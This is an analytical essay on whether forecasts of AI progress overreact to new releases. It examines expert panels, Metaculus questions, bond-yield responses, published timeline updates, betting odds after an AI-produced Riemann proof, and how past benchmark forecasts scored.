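The best evidence on how individuals change their minds comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel also includes members of the public and about 60 superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence.

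LEAP surveys its members every month, usually with new questions. It first repeated an old question in Wave 8 (April 20 to May 11, 2026). For that question, panelists estimate how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists divide 100% probability among the levels, and the researchers use these probabilities to calculate an expected level.

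The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those they gave nine months earlier. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by only 0.07. Among the experts and superforecasters combined, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level.

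Those percentages amount to about 40 people revising sharply upward and 29 revising sharply downward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A survey without matched respondents would have shown only a small rise in the average, not that a quarter of the panel had changed their minds substantially, some in each direction. Some of them had presumably learned something, while others may just have been unsure how to use the scale.

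Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the groups. As outsiders, superforecasters have more to learn from public news, so this looks more like learning than a shared mood. The two groups' dates also seem to have converged. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected "advanced AI" in 2060, while AI experts expected it in 2046. In Wave 8, superforecasters expected AGI in 2047, while experts expected it in 2050. The definitions and participants differed between the tournament and Wave 8, so only the change in the gap between the groups is worth noting.

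The median date of 2050 assumes that, at some time before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour to run. Before giving a date, panelists estimated the chance of that agreement, and the median for both groups was 80%. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

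AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which gave a date of 2047, differs from LEAP's in that it asked only AI researchers, included physical tasks and did not require a panel to agree. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that timelines have lengthened. LEAP will need to repeat its AGI question to show which way its members' timelines are moving.

### How experts connect speed with danger

In Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, LEAP asked about risk under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe, for this question, kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance of one related to AI:

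| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress is riskier because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

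These conditional forecasts can help check experts' later reactions. The check also requires a probability for each scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reported 23% for rapid progress, but a reader disputed that figure, so the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose an expert accepts the table's risk estimates and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance. Their risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If a demonstration doubles their probability of rapid progress to 40%, the risk should rise to 5.2%. It would reach only 10% if they became certain of rapid progress, so an expert who went from 3.6% to 15% must also have changed their mind about how dangerous rapid progress is.

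LEAP's experts think the pace of progress matters a great deal to risk, whereas AI Impacts' respondents moved their HLMI forecast thirteen years earlier without raising their estimates of danger. These results are compatible because the difference between AI that assists workers in 2030 and AI that surpasses them is far greater than the difference between HLMI in 2060 and in 2047. LEAP's risk estimates also have deadlines, so part of the fivefold gap by 2100 comes from the greater chance, under faster progress, that dangerous AI exists by then. AI Impacts' main risk question excludes this effect because it is conditional on HLMI arriving.

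Experts therefore connect risk with timelines in their reasoning, but there is no evidence yet that a shift in timelines has raised their estimates of danger. LEAP could test this better by repeating the questions from Wave 9, which closed three months before AI began to solve famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. However, the Institute said that its next wave would cover the benefits of AI instead.

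### What surveys a year apart miss

These surveys are too infrequent to detect a short-lived reaction. Annual checks would almost certainly have missed the brief rise in emergency doctors' tests for lung clots, though they would have caught the nine-year rise in flood insurance. Similarly, an expert survey ten months after ChatGPT's release can detect a lasting change of opinion but not a burst of excitement in December 2022.

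Two surveys also can't show whether a change is fading. Suppose that researchers' date for HLMI jumped from 2060 to 2040 when ChatGPT came out, then drifted back to 2047 by October 2023 without any new evidence. That would be a clear overreaction. But the two surveys would have recorded the same dates if the forecast had instead moved about a year earlier each month as researchers absorbed new results.

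The surveys also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the shift, because in the months between them OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulating it.

A third survey would help show whether researchers overreacted to ChatGPT's release. If the HLMI date had returned to 2055 by 2024, without a slowdown in AI to explain it, overreaction would be the most likely explanation. If the date had moved even earlier, to 2040, researchers probably had not adjusted enough in 2023. Grace wrote in October 2025 that she had run another round of the survey in 2024 and that results were "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog listed no results in May 2026, and in November Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the human benchmark.

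A short-lived reaction can also distort a survey that coincides with it. The 2023 survey was open for less than three weeks. If each major release moved experts' predicted dates five years earlier for a month, a survey held just after a release would record that shift, and readers would mistake it for a trend. This nearly happened in LEAP's Wave 8. On May 8, 2026, three days before the wave closed, METR published a result for Anthropic's model Mythos that roughly doubled the length of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability. Most panelists had probably answered by then, but the published medians combine all replies from the three weeks.

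## How running forecasts moved around individual releases

Running forecasts can detect a month-long jump in opinion that a yearly survey would miss. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people can change their predictions whenever they like. Traders in bond and betting markets change prices all day, and a few specialists publish each revision of their forecasts with their reasons.

### Two Metaculus questions

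One Metaculus question, with more than 1,900 participants, asks when a single AI system will publicly pass a Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine, demonstrate general robotic abilities, and do well on a set of knowledge benchmarks. An older question, from 2016, asks whether human-level AI will exist before 2040.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report that the forecast for the older question rose and fell until early 2022, then climbed steeply and almost without a break from January to June. It climbed again after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by autumn 2023 it was consistently above 95%.

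Neither climb reversed. The first came months before ChatGPT, in the spring of 2022, when Google published the language model PaLM and OpenAI published the image generator DALL-E 2. Specialists followed those releases much more closely than the public did. Yet when AI Impacts surveyed published researchers that summer, their date for high-level machine intelligence had hardly changed since 2016. The Metaculus forecasters and the researchers answered different questions, but the forecasters seem to have reacted to the early 2022 results well before most researchers did.

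A long climb without setbacks is a little suspicious, because nobody should be able to predict which way a rational forecast will move next. Suppose the forecast rose from 60% to 95% in seven steps of five points. Belief movement would be 7 × 0.05², or 0.0175, while uncertainty, p(1 − p), would fall by 0.1925. Movement so much smaller than the fall in uncertainty suggests that forecasters underreacted, edging upwards when the evidence already justified a higher number. But 95% may instead be overconfident, in which case the fall in uncertainty isn't real, and a single series can't distinguish between these explanations.

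The LEAP panel's medians imply a much lower figure, a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, probably in large part because its definition of AGI is stricter.

A forecast above 95% has little room to rise, so Andrews and Farboodi used the other question, which asks for a date, to judge whether individual releases were good or bad news about the speed of progress. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each date with the median 15 trading days after it. The median moved earlier in 17 cases and later in 13.

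The forecast date for AGI moved earlier around 17 of the 30 model releases. A fair coin lands heads at least that often in 30 tosses about 29% of the time, so the count shows no clear tendency for the date to move earlier when a company releases a model. If releases had simply excited people, the date should have moved earlier nearly every time. Over 2025 as a whole it moved later, even though more than half of the releases came that year.

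Some of the 13 delays may not have been reactions to the release. The window lasts about six weeks. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, and who learns nothing during the window, should end it with a median about six weeks later than the one they started with. Uneventful releases will therefore tend to show up as delays. Counting advances and delays also ignores their size, and one advance of three years would outweigh a dozen delays of a month.

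### Forecasts that nobody updates

Mowshowitz notes, in discussing Metaculus's question about the Riemann hypothesis, that many people who enter a prediction on the site rarely revise it. In July 2026 the forecast date for a proof was still in the 2040s. By mid-November, a few days before the proof appeared, it was 2035. He assumes that up-to-date forecasts would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far later than 2026.

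Forecasts that haven't been updated yet can make a group seem to have underreacted to a release when no individual did. Suppose predictions for AGI are spread evenly between 2040 and 2060, so the median is 2050, and a release justifies moving every prediction four years earlier. Each month for four months, a different randomly chosen quarter of the forecasters log in and make that change. The median moves to 2049, then 2048, 2047 and 2046. Each forecaster revised once, by the right amount, but someone who sees only the median sees four successive moves in the same direction, which can look like underreaction.

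They can also hide overreaction. If the first quarter of forecasters had moved their forecasts by eight years instead of four, the median would have been 2048 after a month. That is only half the justified change, although everyone who revised moved twice as far as they should have.

A site can reduce the delay by giving recent predictions more weight, but the people who log in first after a release are probably the ones it impressed most. The weighted median jumps, then falls back as people who were less impressed log in and confirm their old forecasts. The fall looks like fading excitement, even though nobody who changed their forecast has changed it back.

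The Riemann forecast moved in the right direction during the autumn, but not nearly far enough. Häggström notes that in October alone, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. Forecasters may have seen those results and responded too cautiously, or many of them may not have logged in since the summer. We can't tell from the median which explanation is right, and only the first would be a mistake in weighing evidence.

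### Bond yields around 30 releases

Stale forecasts are less of a problem in a heavily traded market, where today's price comes from today's trades. Andrews and Farboodi used US government bond prices to test whether investors treat a new AI model as news about the whole economy. Technology shares would be a poorer guide because their prices also depend on each company's expected profits. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is due, so yields fall when prices rise.

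On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%. Yields were still lower six weeks later. They had started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, possibly because some outsiders see models early. METR, for example, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

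Bond yields move for many reasons, so the researchers checked how easily the pattern could arise by chance. In one test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured yields around those dates. In another, they kept the release dates but shifted the yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This second test allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, but it required leaving out releases after July 7, 2025. In a third test, they checked whether the releases with the largest changes in the Metaculus date also had the largest changes in yields.

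The table shows how often results at least this extreme would occur if releases and yields were unrelated. The figures account for the researchers testing many types of bond at once. "Good news" means the Metaculus date moved earlier around the release.

| Test | Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| Random dates | 17 good news | 0.7% | 4% |
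| Random dates | 13 bad news | 98% | 74% |
| Shifted yields | All except the latest | 8% | 15% |
| Shifted yields | Good news except the latest | 3% | 12% |
| Size of Metaculus change | All 30 | 0.3% | 44% |

The evidence is fairly strong that yields fell over the shorter window, but much weaker that they stayed down for six weeks. Whether they stayed down matters more for telling learning from passing excitement.

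The level of ten-year yields also gives reason to doubt that the falls were permanent. Thirty falls of a tenth of a percentage point would have lowered yields by three points, but they were higher at the end of 2025 than when ChatGPT came out. The three-point total is too crude to take literally, because many releases were so close together that their windows overlap. Still, if the falls were as large as they appear, either much of the effect later wore off or other forces, such as inflation and government borrowing, more than offset it.

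No single event explains the result. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when there were other reasons for bond yields to fall. Leaving out that date, or any other single date, made little difference. With two or three dates removed, yields still fell around good-news releases, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. The pattern also held with controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

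Yields fell clearly around good-news releases but did not rise around bad-news ones. A one-sided reaction like this could distort forecasts over time. Andrews and Farboodi suggest a more innocent explanation, that the bad-news releases were still good news, but less so. The forecast for human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the bad-news ones. But nearly all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was above 95% after that. The forecast is therefore little help in interpreting the 16 releases in 2025.

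The fall in yields is puzzling because economic theory predicts that both hopes and fears about AI should push yields up. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect it to kill them. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release must have had at least one of two effects. Either it lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or it lowered the yearly probability they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points.

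Changed beliefs about extreme outcomes can't fully explain the changes in bond prices. Extinction would make every bond worthless, so a change in its probability should affect the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds in the same proportion. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones.

Other economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect AI to raise growth:

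- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people whose demand sets bond prices expect to earn less, and save more as a result.
- The gains may go mostly to wealthy households, which save a large part of them and so increase the demand for safe assets.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. However, the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear change around the releases.

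Bond yields can show that investors reacted to AI releases, but economists can't tell whether investors overreacted until they know which explanation is right. How far yields should have fallen depends on what investors learned.

Two further findings count against the idea that investors were just caught up in the excitement. First, neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips used by several leading AI companies, moved consistently around the releases, though enthusiasm for AI should affect Nvidia first. Second, the economist Daniel Björkegren, building on an earlier version of the study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Publicity alone would not explain these opposite responses. However, Andrews and Farboodi got similar overall results when they added Meta and DeepSeek,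 whose leading models were open-weight, which weakens this contrast.

### Forecasters who publish their reasons

Dates published by individual forecasters avoid the problem of changing respondents. In 2023 and 2024, most forecasters who have published several dates for AGI moved them earlier. In 2025 most moved them later, and in the first four months of 2026 most moved them earlier again. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford were among those who moved to later dates in 2025. Forecasters define AGI differently, and some changed their definitions between forecasts, so this is only a rough pattern.

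The delay in 2025 could have been justified by the evidence, even though forecasts reversed twice in three years. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, the AI researcher who posts as ryan_greenblatt (2025) explained his reasoning in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, and had thought that by August AI might complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 50% reliability. Instead, progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. The time horizon that METR measures had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

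A forecaster can be right to move their expected AGI date later after a year in which AI improved faster than before, if they had given some chance to even faster progress. Suppose they give a 30% chance to very fast progress, which would bring AGI in 2028, and a 70% chance to the usual trend, which would bring it in 2034. Their expected date is early 2032. After a year slightly better than usual, they lower the chance of very fast progress to 10% and move the trend date six months earlier. Their expected date is now late 2032.

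Someone who had only expected the trend to continue had no such reason to push back their AGI forecast. The 2025 figures were good news for that person, and predicting a later date because GPT-5 felt underwhelming would have been an overreaction.

The most detailed public record of running forecasts comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In April 2025 they and three co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later. Comparing the title with the medians the pair gave afterwards therefore overstates how far they pushed back their forecasts.

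| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

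AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. METR had published an improved version of its time-horizon measurements, and three new models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The update also mentions the commercial success of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year on an annualized basis nine months after its release.

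Kokotajlo revised his forecast by a year and a half partly because one model impressed him. He had thought that an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. So roughly a third of the revision may have come from that impression, and most of the rest from measurements. This is an approximation, because the group's forecasting model does not assume a constant doubling time.

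A judgment like this is not necessarily a distortion. Nobody can measure how long a task AI must handle before a company can do without human programmers, but someone who uses a new model every day can learn something about it. Still, a vivid experience could distort this part of the forecast the most, because no later measurement would directly correct it. Kokotajlo published it as a separate assumption, so readers can at least restore the three-year figure and see how the forecast changes.

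In August the group's dates moved only slightly earlier, but the next change was much bigger. On November 10, ten days before the Riemann proof, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be able to automate all white-collar work.

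Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

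A result that had only a 4% chance under the forecasters' model should make them doubt the model. Suppose they had thought there was a 10% chance that the model badly underestimated the speed-up, and a better model would have given the result a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which raises the probability that their model was wrong from 10% to 53%. A single report can therefore justify a large revision.

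Lifland and colleagues updated in a similar way. Their model simulates many possible futures, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required a factor of about 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

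This treats METR's rough estimate as a measurement. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with AI responsible for 80% of the gain, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, the level the forecasters assumed for May. If they had allowed for the whole range, they would have kept many futures with slower progress and probably forecast a later date. They said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

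The forecasts therefore moved most in response to a statistical estimate, which is far from a vivid demonstration. Forecasters could still have overreacted to it, because they can give too much weight to a number as well as to a spectacle. OpenAI's mathematical results a month earlier may also have made a high estimate easier to believe.

All three revisions in 2026 went in the same direction. This is weak evidence that the forecasters were moving too little each time. A long series of such revisions would suggest that, but the milestone changed along the way and the forecasters work together, so these three count for far less than three independent tests. Their return to earlier dates after 2025 isn't a sign of decay either, since they could point to new measurements in support of each change.

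### Betting odds after the Riemann proof

Few people expected the Riemann proof when it came, and AI models did no better. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude itself gave an effort like this one a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If a proof was equally likely on any day, the Metaculus median date of 2035, nine years away, implied a chance of about 0.8% in any 40 days, or 16 times Claude's figure.

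Mowshowitz thinks the biggest mistake was to ignore that the question itself was evidence that somebody might already have a proof. People rarely ask for the odds of proving the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days unless they have heard something. Claude also identified this mistake afterwards.

After the proof, attention turned to P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A contract on the betting exchange Kalshi pays out if anyone settles the question, either way, before 2028. Its price implied a chance of about 5% in the week before it jumped, and above 50% by November 25.

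Fear may have added to the demand. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) described panic on social media about AI solving the problem and breaking the encryption that protects banks. A solution would threaten encryption only if it provided a practical method of solving hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists expect the opposite answer, a proof that no such method exists.

However, traders also had new evidence that bore directly on the problem. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a claim similar to P ≠ NP but about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), computer scientists have considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The price on November 25 reflected both this result and the Riemann proof, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole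 jump to the drama of the Riemann proof.

Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction but also said the price should already have been above 5%. If he was right about both, part of the jump was a late correction and part was an overreaction, and we can't tell from its size how large each part was. He had no strong view on whether the new price was right.

By the 1/k bound, a trader who believed the 5% price should have seen at most a one in ten chance that it would ever reach 50%. One jump of this kind is therefore surprising but proves nothing. How strong the new evidence had to be depends on where the price should have started:

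| Justified price before the jump | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% | Highest chance of ever reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 20% |
| 20% | 4 | 40% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 60% |

A ratio of 19 would mean that the two November results were 19 times as likely if someone was going to settle P versus NP before 2028 as if nobody was. That is hard to defend, because AI could plausibly have solved both problems and then failed at a much harder one, but a ratio of 4 is easier to accept. So whether the new price was reasonable depends largely on whether October's results had already justified something like 20%. The old price may have been out of date, much like an old Metaculus forecast. Mowshowitz follows prediction markets closely and had not known this one existed, which suggests that few informed people were trading in it.

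The prices for different deadlines are a better sign that something was wrong. With 37 days left until 2027, traders put the chance of a verified solution before then at 16%. If the chance of one before 2028 was 50%, they were implying a 40% chance during 2027, assuming the problem was still open when the year began. Spread evenly, that is about 5% for every 37 days, so they thought a solution was about three times as likely in the next 37 days as in a typical 37 days of 2027.

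That could make sense if traders suspected that a laboratory already had a proof and was checking it, as had just happened with the Riemann hypothesis. We would also expect it from people carried away by the week's news. Mowshowitz considers 16% too high, though not impossible. He thinks the prices for later deadlines, from 2029 to 2035, were too low to be consistent with the others, since a problem with a 40% chance of being solved in 2027 should have a good chance of being solved soon afterwards if it is still open. Traders seem to have revised their prices for the nearest deadlines and neglected the later ones.

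These prices also determine how large a fall would count as decay. If nobody has settled the problem by New Year's Day, the price for 2028 should fall from 50% to 40%, because traders gave a 16% chance of a solution before then. Rational traders would lower the price that much even if there had been no hype. A fall to 15% by the same date, with no sign that AI had stalled in mathematics, would be good evidence that traders had overreacted in November.

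## Whether the forecasts proved too fast or too slow

Forecasts that have come due are better evidence about overreaction than any pattern in how forecasters revised their estimates. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2047 yet, but forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and competition results, and many of those forecasts have come due. If forecasts made after striking demonstrations usually turned out too high, the demonstrations probably distorted them, but if the forecasts were still too low, forecasters should have raised them more.

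### Before and after the first big surprise

In mid-2021 machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks a year ahead. MATH contains problems from competitions for the best American high school students, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%.

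The superforecasters' caution was understandable because the best score on MATH had been about 7% in January 2021, and the benchmark's creators had found that larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower than theirs.

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in the summer of 2022 also expected slower progress than occurred. They thought AI was years away from writing a high school history essay or beating an expert at answering factual questions that are easy to look up. According to the newsletter, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey.

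These misses show that forecasts were too slow before ChatGPT, but not whether the later revisions were the right size. Testing that requires forecasts made after a surprise, and Steinhardt made two. In mid-2022 he gave probabilities for a range of possible MATH and MMLU scores in July 2023. The actual MATH score was slightly below his median, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was somewhat above it, at the 66th. If the surprise had made him overreact, both scores would probably have fallen near the bottom of his range. Two questions are a very small sample, but the results suggest that he learned from the surprise and that it did not distort his judgment.

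Researchers have also expected progress too soon. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey were fairly accurate overall, but progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language. They answered in May and June, about two months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a widely watched match. The match may have made them too optimistic about games. But nobody had asked them the same questions beforehand, and the match doesn't explain why they also overestimated progress in robotics.

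### Four misses with one cause

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release, so it is a good record of what careful people expected beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. Four of them concern AI performance, and participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

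| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so the table is closer to one big surprise than to four. A forecaster could have given such improvement a 3% chance, expected all four results to follow from it, and ended up with low numbers in every row. Multiplying each group's probabilities together gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

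The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so tournament forecasters do not underestimate every technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

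The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about their own fields, which happened to match AI's rapid progress. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

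Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where those rules work well, so this failure is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it may seem. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend.

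### How o3 affected the forecasts for 2025

The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. The survey's organiser, AI Digest, recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. The respondents were unusually bullish, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
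|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
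| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

SWE-bench is the closest thing here to a documented case of a demonstration inflating forecasts. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It raised the best score from 55% to 71.7%. Some respondents argued that coding tasks particularly suit such models, and that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The median forecast was 7 points too high. It might have been higher still if everyone had known about o3. The organisers took several weeks to update the scores they showed respondents, and some seem to have reasoned from the old 55%.

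Even so, someone who predicted no further progress after o3 would have made a bigger error, guessing 9 points too low. The same model had also raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, and the median forecast for that benchmark was off by less than a point. Respondents who dismissed o3 as hype would have been far off on that question.

The scenario *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Predicting no change would have been much more accurate.

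Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 would have given only about $19.2 billion.

The only other thing respondents overestimated was how much the public would worry about technology. People who follow AI closely may assume that everyone else finds it as striking as they do.

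### A year's forecast reached in three weeks

In the spring of 2026, LEAP's members predicted what METR's 80% time horizon (the longest software task AI can complete with 80% reliability) would be at the end of the year. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

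The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, which matches its long-run average, but it had been doubling much faster since 2024. Doubling every four months would take it from 1.5 hours to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts also gave 2030 as the median date for an eight-hour horizon, which implies that growth would slow sharply after 2026, to little more than one doubling in three or four years. Superforecasters gave 2028. At four months per doubling from the Mythos Preview result, the horizon would have passed eight hours in about October 2026.

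The current value is hard to establish because the tests are no longer difficult enough for the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the figures, added no model between the May result and August, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested a newer model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged the advance "roughly on-trend". If the four-month trend continued from May, the value would reach about 10 hours in early December, three times the experts' forecast for the end of the year.

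Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1, more than four times what the trend implies for that date. Naam converted this figure from models' scores on a general index of AI ability rather than measuring it directly. LEAP's medians would be too low whether Naam's figure or the trend's is used.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, made a similar mistake. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She had started from the long-run trend and raised her forecast slightly in case progress had sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that by March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months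 after the previous record holder. The estimate was extremely uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

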